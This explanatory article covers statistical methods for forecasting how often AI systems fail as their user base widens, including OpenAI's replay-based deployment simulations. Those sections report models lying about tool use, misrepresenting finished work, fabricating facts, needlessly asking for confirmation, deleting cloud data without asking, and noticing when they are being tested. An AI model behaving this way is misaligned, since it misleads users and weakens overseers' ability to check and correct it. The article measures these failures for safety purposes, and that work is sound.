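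Cruise later shut down its programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. An average safety record for the driverless cars on the road today would leave out Cruise's cars. This survivorship bias could mislead anyone estimating how safe the next company's cars will be.

A company that wants to remove the driver needs a log of how often drivers took over and an estimate of what would have happened if they hadn't. It can make that estimate by replaying those moments in simulation.

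## Reweighting early data to match later users

A developer can forecast a failure rate by reweighting its early data. It measures how often failures occur with each kind of early user, estimates how common each kind will be later, and averages the early rates using the later shares. Waymo uses the same arithmetic to compare its cars with human drivers, weighting the human crash rate in each small area by its own mileage there. Reweighting gives the right answer only if failures are as frequent with later users as with early users of the same kind.

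### The correction step by step

The developer first defines the target population by specifying who will use the system, for what, where and when. "Accountants at small American firms preparing clients' tax returns next spring" is specific enough to look up what share of the population each kind of user makes up, while "the public" is too vague. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists four ways in which a study can differ from its target: the people, the setting, the treatment (its timing or the staff's training, for example) and how researchers measure outcomes. Most correction methods adjust only for the people and assume that the rest stays the same. If later accountants get a newer model, or the developer starts counting failures differently, reweighting won't correct for the change.

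Next, the developer chooses the traits to adjust for. A trait affects the forecast only if the share of users who have it changes and the failure rate differs between people who have it and people who don't. The mix of time zones may change completely as a product spreads, but this doesn't matter if the system fails equally often in all of them. Adding irrelevant traits makes the forecast noisier. To forecast the savings from the Opower energy letters, Allcott removed traits one at a time, starting with the one whose effect was hardest to tell from zero.

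The traits used for reweighting should also be ones that the system's performance can't change. "Sessions that hit trouble", for example, would make a bad group. Anthropic notes that experts using Claude Code hit trouble less often than novices, and estimates that experts' troubled sessions are worth about twice as much on average. Experts' troubled sessions are therefore probably attempts at harder problems, so comparing them with novices' would mean comparing different work.

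The developer then estimates the failure rate r for each combination of traits and averages the rates using each combination's share of the target population, s′:

Forecast failure rate = Σ s′ × r

Equivalently, it can give every early use a weight and take the weighted average. If s is the combination's share of early use, the weight is

w = s′ / s

The two methods agree because s × w = s′. Weights are convenient because the developer can reuse them for other questions, such as how often later users will abandon a task.

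The forecast depends on two assumptions. Let Y be 1 if a use fails and 0 otherwise, let X be the measured traits, and let D be 1 for early uses and 0 for uses in the target population.

The comparability assumption is that early and later cases with the same measured traits have the same expected outcome. For every combination x in the target population,

P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 0)

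Overlap means that every kind of case in the target population also occurs in the early data:

if P(X = x | D = 0) > 0, then P(X = x | D = 1) > 0

Statisticians call the comparability assumption external unconfoundedness. Allcott needed only a weaker version because he was forecasting the difference in electricity use between households that got a letter and households that didn't. If later households used more electricity for some unmeasured reason, that would raise usage in both groups and could cancel out of the difference. A failure rate has no control group, so any unmeasured difference between early and later users that affects failures will bias the forecast.

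The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Adjusting for more traits makes comparability more believable but leaves fewer cases for each combination of traits. Anthropic's Claude Code study sorts sessions by five levels of expertise, nine kinds of work and 23 groups of occupations, which gives 1,035 combinations. A developer with 1,000 early sessions would have fewer than one session per combination on average.

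### A worked example

In Anthropic's June 2026 figures on Claude Code, about 23% of novices' sessions ended without even partial success, compared with about 8.5% of more expert users' sessions. This example counts those sessions as failures and uses invented figures for novices' share of all sessions, 10% early on and 60% later.

| Group | Early share | Later share | Failure rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
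| Novices | 10% | 60% | 23% | 6 |
| Everyone else | 90% | 40% | 8.5% | 0.44 |

The early failure rate is 0.10 × 23% + 0.90 × 8.5%, or about 10%. The forecast for later use is 0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 8.5%, or about 17%. The increase comes entirely from the change in each group's share, since the failure rate within each group stays the same.

Reweighting makes the forecast less precise. If the developer has 1,000 early sessions, only 100 come from novices, and those 100 now supply 60% of the average. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of sessions drawn at random from the target population that would give an equally precise estimate:

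Effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Over all the early sessions, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,778, so the effective sample size is about 265. The formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups, but novices' outcomes vary more, so the exact figure is closer to 220. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which puts the later failure rate between 12% and 22% even if both assumptions hold.

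The example leaves out severity, counting a broken hobby script and a wrong tax return as one failure each. Failures per session rise about 1.7-fold, but if the average failure also did twice as much damage later, harm per session would rise about 3.5-fold.

Reweighting also assumes that later novices are like early ones. A novice who tried a coding agent in early 2026 had probably chosen to, and may have been unusually patient or curious. If later novices failed 35% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 24% instead of 17%. If better models brought novices' rate down to 12%, the overall rate would be less than 11%, barely higher than at the start.

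The rates are also imperfect for a real forecast. Because Anthropic adjusted them for the kind of work, they leave out any effect of novices doing different kinds of work. They also exclude automated use, in which a program rather than a person runs Claude Code. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity.

### Where the later shares come from

A developer can count its early users but has to estimate who will come later, and national labour statistics are an obvious starting point. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of American employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) links 35% of conversations on Claude.ai to tasks from those occupations. Dividing the employment share by the conversation share would give these conversations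 a weight of about 0.1.

That weight would probably be much too low. The 3.4% is a share of workers, while the 35% is a share of conversations, many of which may come from people in other jobs who want some code. Programmers may also remain heavier users than other workers. Suppose 70% of people in computer and mathematical jobs eventually use the system, compared with 40% of other workers, and that those who do use it five times as often as other users. They would then account for about 24% of uses, seven times their share of employment.

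Adoption surveys can replace some of these guesses. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they used generative AI for. The results give an adoption rate for each task and occupation, which a developer could combine with employment figures.

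Bick and colleagues compared the task shares in their survey with those from the chat logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The researchers think much of the disagreement comes from labelling. A program that classifies chats usually has no information about the user's job, so it may label a lawyer's work on a brief as editing rather than drafting legal documents. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats are labelled as editing written materials, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes that task. A developer that took early shares from chat logs and later shares from a survey would mistake this difference in labelling for a change in users, so developers should label both sets of data the same way.

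Measured adoption also depends on what a survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, and 41% of workers used generative AI at work, while 54% of workers were at firms that used large language models and 78% were at firms that used AI of any kind. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of American firms but have only 27% of the workers, so a developer who weights by firm will forecast for a very different population from one who weights by worker.

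Small changes in wording can also shift the shares. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Reported adoption rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing and 10.6 in professional services. From Allen's figures, professional-services firms seemed nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* suggests that the Census Bureau's single general question may also miss many firms that would answer yes to a European survey's list of eight specific technologies.

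Fortunately, an error in the shares has a limited effect on the forecast. With two groups,

Error in forecast = error in novices' share × (novices' rate − others' rate)

In the worked example the rates differ by 14.5 points. If novices turn out to be 40% or 80% of later users instead of 60%, the forecast is wrong by 2.9 points. The same mistake would matter far more for a type of failure that is common among novices and very rare among experts.

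A developer often knows the later share of each trait but not of each combination. It may expect 60% novices and 30% medical users without knowing how many will be both. In that case, it can use raking: it scales the weights to match the expected share of novices, scales them again to match the share of medical users, and repeats until both match. Bick and colleagues use raking to match their survey to government data. Raking keeps the early relationship between the traits, so its results will be misleading if medical users were mostly experts at first but are mostly novices later.

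### Transporting results from experiments

In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) propose similar corrections for experiments on programmers. Such experiments often rely on students because professionals are expensive to recruit. Frattini and colleagues argue that researchers could combine a small experiment with a larger set of records on who works in the profession to "transport" the result from the students to the professionals.

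Its example is AI assistance in code review, where a programmer looks for defects in someone else's code. Suppose the assistant helps inexperienced reviewers most, because experts would have found the same defects without it. An experiment mostly on students will then overstate how much the assistant helps the profession as a whole. This sample has too many novices, while early users of AI products often include too many experts, but reweighting works in both cases.

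Frattini and colleagues tested this on simulated data. They generated 1,000 programmers and made the less experienced ones more likely to join the experiment, and about 175 took part. The true average benefit across all 1,000 was 16.7 points on an arbitrary scale of performance. They repeated the simulation 50 times and compared four ways of estimating the benefit.

The simple difference between participants with and without AI greatly overestimated the benefit. A regression that modeled the benefit as changing linearly with experience was closer but still too high, because the true benefit fell along a curve.

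The reweighting method gave roughly the right answer on average, but its estimates varied widely. Years of experience takes too many values to sort people into simple groups, so the method estimates each person's chance of being in the experiment and weights participants by the inverse of that chance. A participant with a 5% chance counts four times as much as one with a 20% chance. When some people have a very small chance, a few participants' results can dominate the estimate.

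The most accurate method predicted outcomes with regression instead of weighting them. It fitted one model to the participants who had AI and another to those who didn't, used both to predict a result for each of the roughly 825 people outside the experiment, and averaged the differences between the two predictions. A developer estimating a failure rate would need only one such model. Both models in the simulation were straight lines, so the method might do worse where the true relationship is more curved.

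The simulation shows that the arithmetic can work when its assumptions hold, but it can't show that they hold in practice, because Frattini and colleagues generated the data so that experience was the only trait that changed the benefit. They warn that adjusting for experience may not remove all of the bias if other, unrecorded traits matter. They also point out that years of experience are a crude measure of skill, since someone who has worked twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good.

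They also advise against extrapolating to kinds of people who had no chance of joining the experiment, because no statistical method can recover the effect for them. In their illustration, the most experienced participant had 33 years of experience, so the results don't extend to someone with 40. They recommend reporting the range the data cover and recruiting a few senior engineers rather than many more students.

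In the worked example, adding 100 novice sessions to the original 1,000 would cut the margin of error from 5.0 points to 3.6. The developer would need about 1,000 more sessions with the usual early mix of users to get the same margin.

### Traits nobody recorded

Reweighting can't correct for a trait that is missing from the data. Suppose half of the early novices are cautious and fail 15% of the time, while the other half are careless and fail 31% of the time, which gives the average of 23%. If only a tenth of later novices are cautious, their average will be 29%, and the overall failure rate will be 21% instead of the forecast 17%. Because nobody recorded who was cautious, the developer couldn't foresee this from the early data.

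Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people with the same job and tasks often make different choices about it. Those who choose to use it may differ from their colleagues in ways that also affect how often they fail, and motivation is a likely example. Adjusting for occupation and task would not remove these differences.

Collecting more early data doesn't remove this bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine in mid-2021. The larger one typically had 25,000 respondents and used weights, but its estimates were too high by an average of 37%. The smaller one had about 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%.

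The outcome itself can also determine who enters the data. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that people rate a chatbot's answers mostly because something went wrong or, less often, because something delighted them. It cites one product whose quality appeared to be 34% in the ratings but was about 83%. If quality means the share of good answers, users must have rated bad answers more than nine times as often as good ones. Matching the raters to all users by age or occupation wouldn't fix this, because unhappy users within each group would still respond more often. Here the bias makes the early failure rate too high.

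Social science evidence on adjusting for measured traits is mostly discouraging. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies from two projects in which psychologists at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They forecast the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. The intervals sometimes did worse than unadjusted ones, because the adjustment made the forecasts look more certain than they were.

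Results vary across other studies. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which measured traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites, and another set of experiments in which adjusted forecasts were right on average. In the Opower programme, where reweighting barely changed the forecast, Allcott also tried more flexible formulas and better-matched households. These reduced forecast errors among the first ten sites by only about 5%, so a more elaborate adjustment for the same traits would probably not have corrected the forecast for later sites.

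Jin and colleagues found that the unmeasured difference between two sites, in standard deviations, was usually no larger than the measured one. A forecaster could therefore use the measured difference to decide how much to widen the margin of error.

This rule is useful only when the mix of users changes slightly. In the worked example, the standard deviation of being a novice is 30 points in the early data, so a rise in the novices' share from 10% to 60% is a shift of 1.67 standard deviations. The standard deviation of failure within groups is also about 30 points, so the rule would allow a forecast error of 49 points, which is too large to be useful. If the share rose only to 15%, the allowed error would be about 5 points. Jin and colleagues also limit the rule to sites that differ in many small, accidental ways. They say it may not apply when the recruitment strategy changes, such as from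 students to middle-aged people, and a product's spread from enthusiasts to the public looks more like that kind of change.

### Predicting a later cohort from an earlier one

A developer can test the comparability assumption on users it already has. It reweights the failure rates of people who signed up in January to match the people who signed up in June, then compares this forecast with the June group's actual failure rate. Both groups should use the same version of the product and be compared over the same period of use, such as each person's first month. Otherwise, product changes or users' practice could explain any gap between the forecast and the result. The June figures in this table are invented.

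| | January sign-ups | June sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' share of sessions | 10% | 30% |
| Novices' failure rate | 23% | 33% |
| Everyone else's failure rate | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Overall failure rate | 10.0% | 15.9% |

Reweighting the January rates gives a forecast of 12.9% for June. The overall rate rose by 5.9 points, and the change in mix explains 2.9 of them. The other 3.0 points arose because June's novices failed more often than January's, which violates the comparability assumption.

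*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in performance in the same way, then looks for subgroups that did much worse. The second step matters here because the error is 3.0 points overall but 10 points among novices. If some types of June user were absent in January, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes comparing failure rates only among the types present in both groups. It separately reports the effects of replacing each group's own mix of users with this shared mix.

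The developer can also use a failed test to revise the forecast. Using June's rate for novices raises the forecast for a population with 60% novices from 17% to 23%. Even that may be too low if each new wave of novices is less motivated than the last. Forecasting several cohorts in turn would show whether the error is growing.

Passing the test is weaker evidence. June's novices might be less cautious than January's but bring easier tasks, and these differences could cancel out in June but not in the next cohort. A test on people who chose to sign up also can't show that the forecast will hold for people whose employers require them to use the system.

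The test also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 sessions from each cohort, the margin of error on the gap between forecast and outcome would be about 3.6 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish the 3.0-point error in this example from chance. With 4,000 sessions from each, the margin would be about 1.8 points, which is small enough. A developer using real logs would need more sessions, because sessions from the same person tend to have similar outcomes.

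## Testing whether earlier conversations predict later failures

OpenAI has run a test of this kind on ChatGPT, with far more data. It has a new model answer old conversations, counts how often the model misbehaves, and compares that rate with the rate in real use after release. Two OpenAI researchers then repeated the test on public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their results are probably the most direct evidence so far on whether early use of AI predicts later failures.

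### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 as the successor to GPT-5.2. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and deletes everything that came after each message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. Another model, the grader, labels each reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave in that way after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the same grader labels a sample of its real replies.

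Each reply here counts as one use, and it counts as a failure if the grader puts it in one of 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model came out. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

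All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software built on the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with attached files, such as a lawyer's request to review an uploaded contract. The study therefore provides little evidence about many of the professional uses for which a developer would most like a forecast.

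### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In the 13 cases where a disallowed-content category's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%).

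Part of that gap comes from one category, extremism. The models gave no unsafe replies to the usual test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted this as a miss three times. Without extremism, the simulation still does better, but by a smaller margin. It scores 9 of 10 against the usual test's 7 of 10, or 20 of 27 against 16 of 27 if smaller changes are included.

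Forecasts of failure rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation was easier to achieve because GPT-5.4's real rates varied so widely, from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. Even a crude forecast would put the common and rare failures in roughly the right order.

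Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, and it did about as well as the simulation. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. This table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the three categories where the simulation improved most on the no-change forecast, followed by the three where it did worst by comparison.

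| Behaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The no-change forecast was also too low, by a factor of about three.

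The average score depends heavily on two categories, fabricated facts and lying about tools, because it gives more weight to common failures. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have been ahead, and without lying about tools, it would have been much further behind. An earlier version of the comparison looked better for the simulation only because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268.

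The simulation did beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. But a no-change forecast will do badly wherever the rate changes a lot, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. The last known failure rate is hard to improve on when the product and its users change slowly, but a developer entering a new market has no such rate to use.

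### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test

A forecast from old conversations can go wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Only the first error, a composition effect, has to do with users. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Because this removed the difference in what people asked for, any remaining gap between the simulated rate and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the test conditions or chance.

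Let R be GPT-5.4's real failure rate, N its simulated rate on its own conversations, and O its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's older conversations, which is the original forecast. Then

O / R = (O / N) × (N / R)

The first factor on the right is the error from changed conversations, and the second is the error from unrealistic test conditions. In an invented example, O is 12 per 100,000, N is 10 and R is 20. The older conversations make the forecast 20% too high, but the test conditions halve it, so the forecast is 40% too low. Because the two errors partly cancel, a developer who saw only the overall error would underestimate how unrealistic the test was.

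In the real data, unrealistic test conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic test, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the test conditions must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT used, a problem they have since fixed. Tools such as web search are harder to reproduce because their results keep changing.

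The 2.5-fold limit is encouraging evidence about changes in how people use ChatGPT, but it covers a short period, and most of the users were probably the same people throughout. The older conversations ended on 31 January 2026, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates between 12 and 26 March.

Rates also varied from week to week under the same model, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of it may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. A rate from the first few weeks after a release may not hold for the following months, and Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

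Models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and replaying real conversations removes this common flaw in tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the share was at least 98.9%.

OpenAI has kept changing the simulation. In April, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the simulation "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the typical error from test conditions was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now also simulates the old model on the same conversations and compares the two simulated rates, which cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. But the changes made it impossible to check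 the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against what happened. To learn from its forecasts, a developer has to keep using the old measurement method until the results are in.

### Conversations from ChatGPT's first years

A gap of a few months is too short to test how well early adopters' conversations predict failures among a much larger public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a longer gap in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, if they agreed to let their chats be released with identifying details removed.

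Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, rewrite the final reply in each. They used a grader based on GPT-5 to check for 19 kinds of failure, then compared the results with each model's failure rates in real ChatGPT use two to three years after people wrote the WildChat messages.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of roughly three on average. If the forecast was 30 failures per 100,000 replies, the true rate would typically be about 10 or about 90. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but often not to show whether a new model is better than the last, since most rates changed less than threefold between models. When Williams and colleagues used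 WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of the error had little to do with the age of the conversations. Williams and colleagues reported an average error of 2.44-fold with the older WildChat conversations and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

Old conversations could bring out a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, so nobody could have reported it in 2023. But when GPT-5.1 answered ordinary questions from the 2023 WildChat conversations, calculator hacking occurred about as often as it had in real use.

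### How close this comes to a test of early-user bias

Unlike most comparisons of early and later users, the WildChat test uses the same model to answer both sets of conversations, so model improvements can't explain the difference in results. That difference comes from the conversations themselves, plus any error from the test conditions.

The people in WildChat were early users, but they were also volunteers who had found a site for AI developers and agreed to let strangers read what they typed, so they may have avoided questions about their health, debts or marriages. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. If a failure rate estimated from WildChat is wrong, it could be because its users came early or because they were willing to publish their chats. Replaying ChatGPT's own conversations from 2023 would be a cleaner test,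 if OpenAI still has them and its users' permissions allow it.

The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show whether users catch errors, and no one measured harm to users. A model graded the replies, and if it missed half the failures in both the old and the new conversations, the forecasts would look just as accurate. Some categories are also narrower than their names suggest. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, so a wrong drug dose doesn't count if the reasoning treats it as correct. Such mistakes may well be the most important failures in medicine, law and finance, and these studies don't test whether early users' conversations predict them.

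### Forecasts for new kinds of use

The WildChat forecasts were much worse for failures that mostly occur when a model works as an agent. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work and promising to continue a task in the background. They report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest.

The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The paper also reports an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. If both figures used the same kind of average, the error in the six could not be much more than about fivefold. A few extreme misses may account for most of the 37-fold figure, since one or two extra cases can change the ratio greatly when a failure is rare. The conclusion that forecasts were worse for agents is safer,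 because forecasts for the six categories were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for chance in small counts.

The likely reason is that people in 2023 mostly used chatbots to chat. Few of their messages asked for long tasks with many tools, so the models had few opportunities to lie about a tool or falsely claim to have finished a job. Reweighting would help little, because there are hardly any suitable conversations. Even the later data came from ChatGPT, where agents are less common than in Codex, so forecasts for a coding agent might be even worse.

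Early chat data can therefore give a rough but useful forecast of failures in later chat, at least for the kinds of failure that OpenAI tracks. The same data is a poor basis for predicting failures once the same public starts using agents. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model after a major product change. Its simulations also can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, even if the users are similar.

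OpenAI replays its own employees' coding tasks to forecast how agents will behave. Another model simulates the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when employees used the model. The result is limited as evidence that earlier models' use can predict a new model's failures, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

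For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original employee sessions, so these simulations were less convincing than the ChatGPT ones. The result was similar after excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness, with about 57% fewer severe flags for Astra.

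Employees of an AI company are among the earliest and most expert adopters. OpenAI cautions that these results don't directly measure safety among outside customers, who use the agent differently. It could test how much this difference matters by applying the same monitor to customers' coding tasks and comparing the rate of severe flags with the rate it forecast from employees' usage.

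## Estimating failure where early data have no comparable cases

Reweighting requires early cases of every kind that will occur later. If only programmers have used a model before a hospital adopts it to check drug doses, the early data may contain no dose checks to reweight. A developer can still calculate how high the later failure rate could be, narrow the range of possible rates with an assumption, or collect the missing cases before many people depend on the system.

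### When nothing has failed yet

Suppose a system has handled n uses without a failure. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

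That limit applies only to uses like those 3,000. If they were all programmers' hobby scripts, none were dose checks, and the record is compatible with any failure rate for dose checks, including 100%, because (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for any p. If 60 of the 3,000 uses had been dose checks, the developer could apply the rule to those 60 alone, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for age and gender subgroups in drug trials. The limit for dose checks would then be 5%, fifty times the limit for all uses.

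Even for familiar uses, the 3/n limit can be too low. If the 3,000 uses came from 100 people, and each person's uses either all fail or all succeed, there are only 100 independent observations and the limit is 3%. The 3/n limit also assumes that every failure is noticed and recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. If only a share d of failures is recorded, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With a tenth of failures recorded, 3,000 uses with no recorded failures give a limit of 1%.

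The rule can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this gets worse when people combine several such limits. For example, a developer that has seen none of ten kinds of failure in 3,000 uses might add up ten limits of 0.1% and get 1%. But because none of the uses had any of the ten kinds of failure, the limit on all ten together is still 0.1%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using other available information instead of relying on a deliberately cautious limit. If a similar product failed in 2 of 100 dose checks, a developer could treat those checks as its own first 100. After 300 clean checks of its own product, its estimate would be 2 in 400, or 0.5%. Before it has run any checks, its estimate is the borrowed 2%, which is reliable only to the extent that the two products are alike.

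### Worst-case bounds

Later use will usually mix familiar cases with new ones. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate what the data imply about such a mixture without guessing at the missing part. Let q be the share of later use that is of a kind never observed, r the failure rate for the familiar kinds and u the unknown rate for the new kind. The overall rate is

F = (1 − q) × r + q × u

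Suppose a share q of later use has no comparable cases in the early data, and the rest fails at rate r. The failure rate u for the new cases could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the overall failure rate F must lie between (1 − q) × r and (1 − q) × r + q. For example, if 20% of later use is new and the rest fails 2% of the time, the overall rate is between 1.6% and 21.6%.

These bounds are always q apart, so data on a million more uses of the familiar kind would not narrow the range. To narrow it, the developer needs either an assumption about the new kind of use or some data on it.

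| What the developer assumes or learns about the new kind | Its failure rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100% | 1.6–21.6% |
| It fails at most five times as often as the rest | 0–10% | 1.6–3.6% |
| It fails at least as often as the rest, and at most five times as often | 2–10% | 2.0–3.6% |
| 60 test uses produce no failures | 0–5% | 1.6–2.6% |

In this example, 60 tests of the new use with no failures lower the upper limit more than the fivefold assumption does. If three of the 60 tests failed, the 95% upper limit for the new use would be about 12%, and the overall limit about 4%.

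### What could justify a multiplier

A developer that assumes a multiplier of five needs evidence for it, and past expansions are an obvious source. Suppose the developer has entered three new professions, where its product failed 1.5, 2 and 3 times as often as among existing users. If the fourth profession is like the others, its multiplier still has a one-in-four chance of being the highest yet. A developer would need 19 past expansions to lower that chance to one in twenty, and few have that many.

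Differences within existing data can also help estimate failure rates for later users. Novices using Claude Code failed to reach even partial success nearly three times as often as more expert users, so multiplying the early failure rate by two would look too low for a novice group. In medicine, severely high potassium was three to six times as common among American patients taking spironolactone as in the drug's trial, so even a multiplier of five might have been too low.

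A developer could also calculate the multiplier from its parts. If tests suggest that errors will at most double, and that the share of errors nobody catches will rise from 20% to at most 50%, uncaught errors will be at most five times as common.

When no multiplier is convincing, the calculation can start from the highest acceptable failure rate. If a hospital can accept an overall failure rate of 3%, the new kind of use can fail up to 3.5 times as often as the rest. Its staff then only have to judge whether a multiplier of 3.5 is plausible, which may be easier than choosing one without comparable cases.

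### Bounds for unreported failures

The same reasoning applies to failures missing from the record. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) break down expected loss much as the earlier formula breaks down expected harm, but they let the chance that a failure leads to harm depend on the level of automation. They propose using Manski's bounds to show how much unreported incidents could change an apparent link between automation and harm.

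Suppose highly automated systems cause three times as much reported harm per deployment as closely supervised ones. If up to half of the incidents in either group went unreported, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6. If up to two thirds went unreported, it could be anywhere from 1 to 9, so automation might make no difference.

Srivastava and Sah also recommend the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be to explain the whole association. For a ratio R, it is

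E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

To fully explain a ratio of 3, an unmeasured trait such as poor management would have to be linked to both high automation and harm by a factor of about 5.4 (the E-value). A high E-value does not rule out bias from missing reports, which is a separate problem.

The framework has not yet been tested empirically, and its main example estimates the chance of failure from a single disaster. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah treat this loss as if it were the average loss to expect, and infer that the software release had about a 98% chance of failing. But one release chosen because it failed can't show how often similar releases fail. They say a proper test would need near-miss logs and the number of deployments the incidents came from.

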